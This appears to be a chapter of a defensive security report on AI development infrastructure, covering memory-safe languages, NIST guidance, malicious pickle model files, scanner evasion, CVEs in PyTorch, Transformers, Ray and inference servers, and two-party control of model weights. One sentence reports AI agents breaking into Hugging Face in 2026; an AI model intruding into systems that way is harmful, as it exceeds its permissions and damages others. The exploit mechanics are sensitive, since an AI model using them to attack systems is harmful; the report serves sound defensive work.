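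Threat modelling takes place before the code is written. Engineers draw the planned system, mark what is valuable and where outsiders can send data, and ask what could go wrong at each point. At Tarn, this might show that the launcher does not need permission to read finished weights. Removing that permission would make a later break-in much less damaging. Threat modelling cannot find coding mistakes, depends on how well the participants can imagine what might go wrong, and goes out of date when the design changes.

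In code review, a second person reads a change before it takes effect. Of the five methods, it is the best at finding missing permission checks, because the reviewer may know that teams are not supposed to see each other's results, while a tool has only the code. But people get tired, and a reviewer who sees only the changed lines may miss how they interact with the rest of the program. Subtle memory errors are also easy to overlook.

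Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Many trace untrusted data through a program. Such a tool would mark `job_name` as coming from a user, follow it into the command and warn that it reaches a shell. It can check millions of lines every night, but it finds only the patterns that its rules describe, and it produces false alarms, which programmers learn to ignore. Better engineering cannot eliminate both missed flaws and false alarms. Computer scientists have proved that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it ever does a particular forbidden thing, so a tool that always gives an answer must sometimes be wrong.

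Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of deliberately strange inputs and watches for crashes. It is very good at finding memory errors in software that reads files. Purely random inputs rarely get far into the program. If a file must start with a particular four-byte code, random guessing takes 2³², or about 4.3 billion, attempts on average, which is five days at 10,000 attempts a second. Modern fuzzers track which parts of the program each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach new parts. If the program checks the code one byte at a time, such a fuzzer can get past it in a few thousand attempts. Fuzzing still can't find flaws in code that no input has reached, and it would miss Tarn's permission flaw because giving a file to the wrong person doesn't cause a crash.

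Dependency scanning checks a program's outside components against databases of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's forum software still contained the flawed image tool about a year after the tool's developers had fixed it. A scanner can flag that kind of delay if the flaw is in its database, but it can't detect zero-days. It may also miss code that a programmer copied into a project without recording its origin, and it raises alarms about flaws in functions the program never uses.

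Review, static analysis and fuzzing work best together, but their benefits do not simply multiply, because some flaws can be detected by only one method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 200 flaws and each method finds 70 per cent of the flaws it can detect. If every method could detect every flaw, and their misses were independent, about five flaws would survive all three (200 × 0.3³). But if 40 of the flaws are missing permission checks, which only the human reviewer can detect, 12 of those would survive along with about four of the others, and a better fuzzer would not catch any of the 12.

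### Memory-safe languages

In 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported that about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory errors, and that this share had hardly changed in over a decade. In 2020 the developers of Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, reported that memory errors also made up about 70 per cent of 912 serious security bugs found since 2015. Both companies had invested heavily in code review, analysis and fuzzing. These methods had not eliminated memory errors, but they may have kept the total number of vulnerabilities much lower, even if the share stayed constant.

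A memory-safe language prevents these errors. Python and Java check every access to a list or array while the program runs, and reclaim memory automatically. Rust, which is fast enough to replace C++ in most uses, makes many of the checks before the program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after its release. Programmers can switch off some of the rules in sections marked "unsafe", as they must for tasks such as controlling hardware.

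The best evidence that this works at scale comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. In 2019 Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code. According to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*, memory errors then fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 per cent in 2024. Google's figures for 2025, which appear to be the latest, put the share below 20 per cent for the first time. Vander Stoep published them in *Rust in Android* (2025) before the year ended but expected little change.

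| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of Android's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | below 20% |

*Sources: Google's 2022 report for that year's figures; The Tech Tribune; Vander Stoep.*

A fall from 223 to 50 in five years means the number halved about every 2.3 years. Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Most new memory errors come from new code. Old code that programmers otherwise leave alone gradually becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws. A company that changes only the language of its new code can therefore expect much of the benefit within a few years.

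The density of flaws fell even more sharply. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Vander Stoep as saying that Android's Rust code has a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities for its size than its C and C++ code. Engineers also had to withdraw Rust changes a quarter as often as C and C++ changes, and spent 25 per cent less time reviewing them. The Rust code is newer and attackers have had less time to study it, so this uncontrolled comparison may exaggerate Rust's advantage. Even if it does so tenfold, a hundredfold difference remains. Rust code can still contain memory-safety flaws, and *Rust in Android* describes one that Google caught shortly before release.

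Safer languages do much less to prevent other flaws. If 223 memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, about 70 were of other kinds. If there were, say, 40 memory errors in 2024, there were about 127 vulnerabilities of other kinds. Perhaps researchers looked harder for other flaws once memory errors became scarce, but there is no sign in these numbers that permission mistakes and other logic errors became rarer.

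AI developers write most of their code in Python, which has this benefit but is far too slow for the arithmetic. Multiplying two square grids of numbers, each 4,096 on a side, takes about 69 billion multiplications. At ten million a second, a plausible speed for plain Python, this would take nearly two hours, while a modern AI chip needs a few thousandths of a second. A line of Python that multiplies two grids therefore only passes their size and location to a library written in C++, which starts a small program on thousands of the chip's processing units at once. Engineers usually write those small programs in a variant of C++ that does not check whether each access stays within the grid. Python's protection does not cover the library or these programs, so a mistake there about the size of a user's input can cause a memory error. Moving these libraries to Rust would be difficult, because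 developers depend on code that chip makers have tuned to their own hardware over many years.

### What NIST added for AI models

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to extend the SSDF to AI, and Booth and colleagues completed the extension, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST has kept the guidance in place. SP 800-218A rates the importance of each SSDF task as high, medium or low and adds advice for people who build models.

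Its most important addition is the advice to treat weights as carefully as source code. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers allow only indirect access to weights, as Tarn's answers-only interface does, and suggest they consider banning all human access. A new task covers protecting weights from theft and alteration. Developers should store weights apart from training data, monitor them continuously and add measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by several people, or computers with no network connection.

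The guidance also adds a new practice for training data. Developers should check data for signs of tampering before they use it, and record where it came from. If they can't know its origin, which is often the case, they should record that too. Another new task is to continuously monitor the systems where developers build models. They should also search those systems for passwords and keys in plain text, like the one in Tarn's settings file.

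Some of the advice reflects differences between models and ordinary programs. A programmer can repair a faulty line and rebuild a program in minutes, whereas a developer who discovers poisoned training data may have to repeat months of training. Booth and colleagues therefore tell developers to consider the cost of rebuilding and to decide in advance when they would withdraw a model or return to an earlier version. They also acknowledge that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly, so a clean scan gives less assurance for a model than for a program.

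The guidance leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems, which is a large gap. A developer could follow all of it and still have a badly protected system for serving customers, which needs constant access to the weights. Some of the ratings are also debatable. Booth and colleagues mention safe model file formats only as something to consider, under a low-priority task, although a model file in an unsafe format can run an attacker's code as soon as a program opens it.

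NIST has since begun to revise the main framework. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft published that December in response to a new presidential order, adds two practices. Producers should continuously improve their security process, and they should make updates reliable by testing them before release and preferably letting customers control when to install them. The second practice addresses failures like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by the end of March 2026, but its *Secure Software Development Framework* page, updated on 13 April, still listed 1.1 as the final version.

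### Process and proof

Critics of such frameworks object that following a process does not prove that the code is secure. The SSDF is open to this objection because it leaves so much to the producer. Souppaya and colleagues say that it is not a checklist, expect companies to apply its practices with different degrees of rigour, and leave each company to define "well-secured". One developer might fuzz its file-reading code every night and another once a year, and both could truthfully say that they follow the framework, even though an attacker needs only one flaw that the process missed.

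This is logically correct, and NIST does not claim otherwise. Souppaya and colleagues say the practices should reduce the number of vulnerabilities, limit the damage from those that remain and prevent recurrences. Testing cannot prove that flaws are absent either. Formal verification can provide mathematical proof, but only of specified properties.

A good process produces claims that outsiders can check. "We review our code carefully" is hard to verify, but a tool can test every change against the claim "No program in our code base passes text to a shell", and an auditor can run that tool. A fall in the number of flaws of a particular class, like the one Google's published figures show for Android, is also evidence, although a company that looks less hard will also find fewer flaws. Customers of an AI developer would learn more from this kind of evidence than from a statement that it follows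 the SSDF.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in 2024. Signatories promised to work towards measurable progress within a year on goals such as wider use of MFA and fewer flaws of at least one class. Hundreds of companies joined, and in November 2026 two former leaders of the effort, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, started their own organisation to develop it further (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

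## Flaws in the software that loads and serves models

Much of the software for training and running AI models began as research code. Its developers shared files with colleagues they knew and worked on clusters (groups of linked computers) that outsiders could not reach. Requiring logins between machines or checking each file would have slowed their experiments without guarding against any particular threat.

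Most researchers build their models in PyTorch, an open-source library. Its functions for training on many machines at once have no authorization step and send messages unencrypted "for performance reasons", according to PyTorch's *Security Policy*. They accept connections from anywhere and run any work sent to them, so anyone with access to the network can run code with the permissions of the person using PyTorch. The developers don't count this as a vulnerability because they intend these functions only for internal networks.

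The old assumptions failed when researchers began to share models with strangers. Anyone can upload a model or dataset to Hugging Face, and anyone else can download and open it with a few lines of Python. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the risk of malicious model files as acceptable when the field was young, but not once sharing became central to it. Datasets carry a similar risk, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited flaws in its software for processing them.

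### How opening a file can run a program

For years most shared models were stored in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. Programmers can define new types of Python object, so no fixed layout would suit them all. A pickle file therefore contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which the loader carries out one at a time. For example, it might take a value, fetch a function from a library, and call the function with that value.

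A pickle file names Python functions that run when the file is loaded, such as one that builds a date. But the format does not limit which functions a file may name, and Python's libraries also include functions that delete files or start other programs. Someone who writes a pickle file by hand can name one of those, and it will run during loading. The loader may still produce a working model, in which case the user notices nothing. Injection flaws also come from confusing data with commands, but the designers of pickle included commands on purpose.

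Weights don't need any of this flexibility because they are just grids of numbers, known as tensors. As PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains, a PyTorch file is normally an archive with the raw numbers in some entries and a pickle in another. The pickle is mostly a table of contents for the numbers, but it can still run a program.

People have uploaded harmful files of this kind to Hugging Face. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that 95 per cent of one set of flagged models used PyTorch. One of them tried to open a connection that would have given an outsider control of the user's machine. Many of the flagged models, including that one, appeared to come from a South Korean research network, and security researchers may have made them, so the number of flagged files is a poor measure of crime.

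A frontier developer mostly loads its own files, but pickle can make those dangerous too. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which it can restart after a failure. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, in *BC-Breaking Change*, cites the case of an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who attacked training on a large cluster partly by hiding code in checkpoints. Every machine that loads such a checkpoint runs the code, so someone with permission to write one file can gain control of a whole cluster.

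### A format with nowhere to put instructions

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle for weights. A safetensors file has three parts, which Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies byte by byte. Here is a complete file for a tiny model with one tensor, a grid of two rows and three columns:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | The number 57, which is the length of the header |
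| 9–65 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}` |
| 66–89 | Six numbers of four bytes each |

The header is in JSON, a simple text format for labelled values. This one describes a tensor with the name "w", made of 32-bit numbers, whose data starts at position 0 of the third part and ends just before position 24. The loader reads the length, then the header, and checks that the sizes agree:

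end − start = rows × columns × bytes per number

or 24 − 0 = 2 × 3 × 4. It also requires the tensors to follow one another without gaps or overlaps and to fill the rest of the file exactly. Then it makes the numbers available to the program.

Nothing in this process looks up a function. If an attacker gave a tensor the name of a dangerous function, the loader would use it only as a label, much as Tarn's repaired job launcher treats whatever the user types as a name. Any free-form notes in the header are only text. The format is safe because it can't store custom Python objects, though this also makes it less convenient.

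A data-only format still needs a loader without memory errors, because a malformed file could otherwise take over the loader. Hugging Face wrote the safetensors library in Rust and kept it to about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for the library behind H5, an older format. The safetensors library also limits headers to 100 megabytes, so that an enormous header cannot exhaust the computer's memory.

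### The audit

Hugging Face, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned an outside review of safetensors before making it their default. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the review in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten problems. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and could not determine the severity of the last.

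The most interesting problem was that the loader did not check that the tensors filled the whole file, so someone could append a second file in another format. One program would then read the result as a safetensors model, while another might read it as a different model. A company could test a harmless model and then serve a harmful one from the same file. The auditors demonstrated the technique with their own report, which opens both as a PDF and as a ZIP archive of examples. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject files with extra data at the end.

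A similar ambiguity arose if a header used the same label twice. Hugging Face's loader rejected such files, but other programs kept either the first entry or the last, so they could load different tensors from the same file. Hugging Face now forbids duplicate labels in its specification, though it acknowledges that other loaders may not enforce this.

Dahlgren and colleagues also found that the script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors opened the original files with unrestricted pickle. A malicious model could therefore attack the machine converting it to the safer format. They count this problem among the nine that Hugging Face resolved, but the fix only added a warning and a confirmation message. Hugging Face did not fix the tenth problem, which concerned empty tensors, because other libraries produce them.

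In EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the sponsors stress that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. This is good evidence that loading a safetensors file will not run code, particularly since the library is so small. The audit's findings were more mixed than the title suggests, as it rated the library strong on memory safety but weak on arithmetic and on checking its input. The auditors also cautioned that a review of limited length cannot find every flaw.

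HiddenLayer, a security company, later showed how a malicious PyTorch model could compromise Hugging Face's service for converting models to the safetensors format. An attacker who controlled the service could have tampered with other people's models that it handled. The attack did not break the format itself.

Safetensors spread partly because it is fast. A program can read one tensor without loading the rest, which cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open model, onto eight chips from ten minutes to 45 seconds. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face. In April 2026 Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that also hosts PyTorch, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). The two teams are working on letting PyTorch save models directly in safetensors.

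### Scanning for malicious files

Many older models are still stored in the pickle format, so Hugging Face scans uploads. Hugging Face says it developed its scanner, picklescan, with Microsoft. The scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them, lists the functions they would call and checks them against a list of dangerous ones.

The list is the weakness because a computer with a typical set of Python libraries has many thousands of functions, and an attacker needs only one that is harmful and not yet listed. Tarn would have had the same trouble if it had tried to filter dangerous punctuation out of job names. EleutherAI conceded in its announcement that the best the platform can do with existing PyTorch files is flag suspicious-looking ones.

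Attackers can also exploit differences between how the scanner and the real loader process a file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan had not flagged. Both files contained damaged pickles, which the scanner could not process properly. Python carries out a pickle's instructions in order, so it ran the harmful ones before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner's handling of broken files. Later that year another company, JFrog, disclosed three flaws that let malicious files past picklescan, whose maintainers had already fixed them.

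Even a perfect list of functions would leave gaps. PyTorch has a tool that lists the untrusted functions and types in a file, but by PyTorch's own account it misses types created only during loading. Scanners are easy to run and catch careless attackers, so a platform with many old files should use them, but a clean scan does not show that a pickle file is safe to open.

### PyTorch's restricted loading

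PyTorch's developers restricted what the loader can do. In weights-only mode, the loader still follows a pickle's instructions, but it cannot import anything and calls only functions on a short list of those needed to rebuild tensors and simple values. If a function is missing from that list, the loader rejects a harmless file, which is much better than letting a dangerous function through, as a scanner with an incomplete list does.

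At first, users had to turn this mode on themselves. PyTorch began warning of a change in version 2.4 and made the mode the default in version 2.6, announced on 29 January (PyTorch, 2025). The developers delayed because the change broke working programs, including those that saved a whole model object instead of only its weights. When the restricted loader rejects a file, the error message includes instructions for approving particular functions, but also a note that switching the restriction off will probably work. The note includes a warning to do this only for trusted files, but a researcher with a deadline may not consider whether the file can be trusted.

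Less than three months later, the public learned that the restricted mode had itself been unsafe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier a malicious file could run code even with the restriction on, and rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, wrote in the advisory reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* that users had been choosing this mode because PyTorch's documentation called it safe.

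The flaw arose because PyTorch's loader also accepted files in TorchScript, a format in which a model carries its own program. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of a talk by Zhou and a colleague at Alibaba Cloud, the loader passed these files to a separate engine that the restriction did not cover. The engine had more than 2,000 built-in operations, some of which could read and write files. PyTorch 2.6 had already fixed the flaw when the advisory appeared, but users of projects that required a specific older version stayed exposed for longer.

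Zhou then found a flaw in the restricted loader's own code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the loader failed to check some of the pickle's instructions and did not compare the declared amount of data with the actual amount. A malicious file could therefore corrupt memory and perhaps run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed this in early 2026. Operating systems that distribute their own copies of PyTorch can lag behind, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the copies in two Debian releases as vulnerable.

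Restricted loading is still far safer than unrestricted pickle, because an attacker needs a flaw in the loader and can no longer rely on the format alone. But it is more complicated than safetensors, and each feature it supports is another place for mistakes. PyTorch's developers have become more cautious about it. In their policy for version 2.6, they called restricted loading secure to their knowledge, though with a larger attack surface than safetensors. They have since documented that memory corruption may still be possible, and in *torch.load*, the current reference page for the loading function, they tell users never to load data from an untrusted source.

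### Code that comes in through the settings

A model's weights file needs a separate program to do the calculations. For many open models, that program is part of Transformers, a Hugging Face library that contains code for hundreds of model designs. Each model comes with a settings file, `config.json`, which describes its architecture. If a design is too new for the library, the uploader can supply Python code with the model. Transformers is meant to run such code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, which is off by default.

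INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a way around that option. Transformers accepted settings from the file without filtering them, including one meant only for internal use. An uploader could use that setting to make the library download Python code from a repository they chose and run it with the user's full permissions. The user only had to load the model normally. Converting the weights to safetensors would not have helped, because the code did not come from the weights file.

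The entry covers all versions before 5.3.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) rates the flaw at 7.8, lower than the PyTorch flaw, partly because the attack requires a user to load the model. This requirement offers little protection, since the library is made for loading models. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the researchers at the security company Pluto who disclosed the flaw found that victims would see no warning. The malicious code could have reached cloud credentials and other secrets on their machines.

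Hugging Face released the repaired version on 3 March 2026 without announcing the flaw, according to an article on longform.social, and the official entries followed on 24 May. A quiet repair gives users time to update before most attackers hear of the flaw, but a skilled attacker could work it out from the change to the library's public source code, and users who saw no security notice had little reason to hurry. Transformers is downloaded 146 million times a month, according to the same article. Many of these downloads come from automated systems that fetch the library repeatedly, so the number of people at risk was much smaller.

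In July 2026 the same safeguard failed in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the security company Zafran found three flaws that let a model run its own code despite the option. An option like this works only if programmers put the check everywhere the library can load outside code, and the number of such places increases as the library grows. It is safer to have one function that checks and fetches outside code, and to forbid the rest of the library from fetching it.

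### Ray and the unlocked cluster

Ray is a framework that spreads Python work across many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it could run any program on the cluster. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* reports that researchers at the security company Bishop Fox discovered the flaw in August 2023 and that the first attacks came in September. It gives the flaw a severity of 9.8.

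Anyscale, which develops Ray, disagreed that this was a flaw. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* argues that Ray is meant to run programs for anyone who can reach the cluster, and that security must be enforced outside Ray, by users who block connections from untrusted machines, including the whole public internet. Anyscale fixed another reported bug, which let a malformed web request run code, but noted that anyone who could exploit it could already run code by submitting a job.

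That argument is correct about the bug, but it does not show that the boundary is well placed. When a cluster's security depends entirely on its network settings, one administrator who opens the wrong port lets outsiders control the cluster. An attacker who gets into the internal network through another program, as in the invented attack that began at Tarn's help desk, is already inside the boundary. In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca argues that Ray could at least have blocked connections from outside the immediate network by default. That would have prevented many of the accidental exposures while keeping Anyscale's design.

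The security company Oligo reported in 2024 that attackers were breaking into Ray clusters. According to TechTarget, Berenice Flores Garcia, the Bishop Fox researcher who had reported the flaw, warned that attackers could learn secrets from commands that users had run earlier. Anyscale listed Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users, though this does not mean that attackers got into their clusters. In a later campaign, attackers built a network of hijacked clusters that spread by itself. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* puts the number of Ray servers that outsiders could reach at over 230,000, but this is not the number that they broke into.

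Ray now lets users of version 2.52.0 and later require a token, a secret that each request must include, according to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-48022*. The record still includes the vendor's position that the report is irrelevant. Because the token is optional, it protects only clusters whose administrators know they need it, and administrators who left a cluster open to the internet probably do not.

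### One mistake in six inference servers

An inference server is the program that runs a finished model and answers users' requests. Large models need several machines or processes, and many developers use a library called ZeroMQ to send messages between them. Its Python version includes a convenient function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. If the server accepts network messages without checking the sender, anyone who can connect can send a pickle that runs a program.

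Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how its researchers found this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in one server after another. Programmers had copied the code between projects, sometimes line for line. The affected file in SGLang, a popular open-source server, began with a comment that someone had adapted it from vLLM, another such server. Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both. The projects responded in different ways:

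| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Replaced the affected engine with a safe default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Added an HMAC check on messages, May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete repairs |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | Made no repair |

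*Source: Oligo Security.*

Meta's and Modular's fixes remove the ability to send instructions at all. NVIDIA's fix uses a keyed hash to check that a message comes from a machine with the shared secret. However, an attacker who steals that secret from one machine could still run code on the others if the messages remain in pickle. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reports that the developers of ZeroMQ's Python library have also addressed the problem, which should help programmers unaware of these cases.

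Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of them clearly on working inference servers. It does not report how many ran the flawed code, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown. Oligo sells a product to detect such attacks, but its main claim is supported by the changes four developers made to their software and by the copied files, which are public.

Dependency scanning would have missed much of this because SGLang's programmers copied a file from vLLM instead of listing vLLM as a dependency. Someone had to search for the code pattern itself. A static analysis rule that rejects any unpickling of network messages would find it in both original and copied code.

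### Safer ways to load and serve models

If Tarn's researchers want to test a stranger's model, Tarn can start by requiring the weights in a data-only format. It should also use such a format for its own checkpoints and internal messages, given what happened at ByteDance. A checkpoint holds more than weights, but most of the rest is also numbers, and the few remaining settings fit in JSON. Using these formats takes some engineering work, but it removes the need to judge whether each file is malicious.

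The next measure is to run no code from a model's repository by default. If a model needs its own code, an engineer can review it and store a fixed copy, so the uploader cannot change it later. The failures in Transformers and Diffusers suggest that Tarn should not rely on the library's option alone. If the machine that loads the model cannot connect to the internet, an attacker cannot use a flaw like CVE-2026-4372 to make it download their code.

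Tarn's internal services should also require authentication, even from machines in the same cluster, and listen only on the network connections they need. PyTorch's argument about performance has some merit for training, where machines exchange enormous amounts of data and checking every message could slow the work. It barely applies to submitting a job, because the check takes a fraction of a second and the job may run for hours.

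Some useful models will still exist only as pickle files. Tarn can open these on a machine with no network connection, credentials or other models, convert them to safetensors and then erase the machine. A malicious file might take over the machine and alter the weights it writes, but whoever made the file gains nothing from this because they chose the original weights anyway. If the machine weren't erased each time, one malicious file could tamper with the next model, which was the danger in a shared conversion service. The delay is small, since even a two-terabyte file, the size of Tarn's own model, takes about 33 minutes to read at a gigabyte per second.

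## From one login to two-person approval

A security key can show that the right person is logging in, but it can't stop that person from stealing. Google required two-factor authentication for every employee's work account and checked each device before admitting it to the company network. Neither measure stopped Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, from copying confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers, because he used his own account and work laptop.

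### An engineer with a valid login

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the prosecutors' account. Ding worked on software for Google's data centres, and his job allowed him to read about the chips, machines and programs that train the company's models. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes app on his laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Google monitored data leaving its network, but copying the text into the notes app first helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a year he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

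Google did not notice Ding's uploads until December 2023, when he uploaded more files during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched its logs and found the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after the first one.

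In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the trial judge threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but found that the evidence supported the theft counts. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s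 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The two sides disagreed about how many other people could have done the same. Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted access to employees whose work related to the documents. The defence told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The theft verdict implies that the jury thought Google had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets, but it doesn't establish how many employees had access. If the defence was right, Google had abandoned least privilege for those documents long before Ding copied them.

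Ding took designs, not model weights. Engineers consult design documents all day, and a company that required a colleague's approval each time would get little done. A developer can require that approval for access to weights because few employees need the files.

### A second person for each request

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access must ask a coworker, give a business reason and accept a time limit. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and noted that large technology companies already used two-party control to guard against insiders and the most advanced attackers. It wanted the control to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and argued that even small AI companies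 could implement it. Anthropic was still introducing the control at the time.

By May 2025 it had a working version for model weights, which it outlined in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Suppose Tarn Labs, the invented developer, adopts the same procedure, and an engineer needs to open a weights file that seems to be damaged:

1. The engineer logs in to the approval system with a physical security key.
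2. The engineer enters a justification, such as "Checksum failed on the June model, need to compare two copies."
3. A second person reads the request and authorizes it then and there.
4. The system opens access for a limited period, perhaps two hours, and closes it automatically.

Approving each request as it arrives is safer than approving a list of names once a year, because a thief who steals an engineer's account must also persuade the approver, who may know that the engineer is on holiday. With a yearly list, the thief could use the account at any time that year. Automatic expiry removes access that people forget to revoke. It also makes monitoring easier, because nobody should have access on most days, and any human attempt to read the weights outside an approved period is suspicious.

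Software has to enforce all of this. The storage system must deny access to anyone without a current approval, and the approval system must block engineers from approving their own requests. That makes the approval system a target, since an administrator who can change its rules alone can also get to the weights without a second person. Tarn therefore has to require a second person for those changes too. Anthropic reported using extra reviews for some changes to its security code and requiring signed commits, which record who made each change.

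Approval to open a file does not control what the person then does with it. The engineer at Tarn might compare the two copies as promised, but might also start sending one of them elsewhere. Egress limits slow such copying. Tarn could also offer a tool that compares the files and returns only the result, so the engineer never has to handle them. Two-party control also does not cover the programs that serve the model, which read the weights continuously with their own credentials.

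### How much a second approval helps

Suppose fifty people can each open the weights alone, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of having their account compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least one account is compromised during the year is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 63.6 per cent.

The chance of exactly one compromise is 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹, or 37.2 per cent. That leaves 26.4 per cent for two or more. An attacker who needs two accounts therefore has much worse odds than one who needs a single account, though a 26 per cent chance each year would still be alarming.

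The real benefit is larger because the attacker needs both accounts at the same time. If Tarn closes one compromise in March, another in October doesn't help the thief. Suppose each compromise starts on a random day and lasts a week before Tarn finds it. When exactly two accounts are compromised in a year, the chance that the two periods overlap is 1 − (1 − 7/365)², or about 3.8 per cent. The overall risk, including years with no compromises, one, or more than two, is about 1.8 per cent.

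| What the attacker needs | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Any one account | 64% |
| Any two accounts during the year | 26% |
| Two accounts at once, if each compromise lasts 90 days | 15% |
| Two accounts at once, if each compromise lasts 7 days | 1.8% |

*Fifty people, each with an independent 2 per cent yearly chance of compromise.*

The extra protection from two-party control depends heavily on how quickly the company detects intruders. If intruders typically stay hidden for three months, most of that protection is lost.

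These figures also cover only attacks in which the intruder takes over a second account to get the second approval. It is usually easier to file a plausible request from one engineer's account and hope that an honest colleague approves it. If approvers accept one false request in ten, and the intruder makes one request from each compromised account, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)⁵⁰, or 9.5 per cent, about five times the risk from two simultaneous week-long compromises. If they accept half, the risk is 39 per cent. An intruder who can keep asking different colleagues until one agrees has a better chance of success, so the system should send each request to a particular approver and show any earlier refusals.

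Repeated requests can wear approvers down, as happened with the contractor at Uber. Approvers also tend to help people they know. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his Google building on three days in December 2023, making it seem that he was at work while he was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Someone who would do that for a coworker might also approve an access request without reading it.

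Shared equipment breaks the assumption of independence. If the same software manages all fifty people's laptops, an attacker who controls it may control every laptop. A mistake in single sign-on can have the same effect, and OpenAI had one in June 2026. If an event that compromises everyone at once has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the total yearly risk can't fall below 1 per cent, however careful the approvers are. Requiring a touch on a security key for each approval helps, but malware could show the approver a harmless request while submitting a different one. A separate device used only for approvals is safer.

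Two people who agree to steal the weights can defeat the rule by approving each other's requests. Fifty people form 1,225 possible pairs, any of which could do this. If Tarn lets 45 engineers make requests and has five people in another department approve them, the number of pairs that could collude falls to 225. But those five become obvious targets for bribery and hacking. Rank can also weaken the rule, since a junior engineer may not feel able to refuse a request from the chief executive.

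Even with these weaknesses, the rule makes theft harder for a lone insider and may deter some from trying. Someone in Ding's position would have had to invent a reason for each visit and tell it to a colleague, leaving a record that investigators could check.

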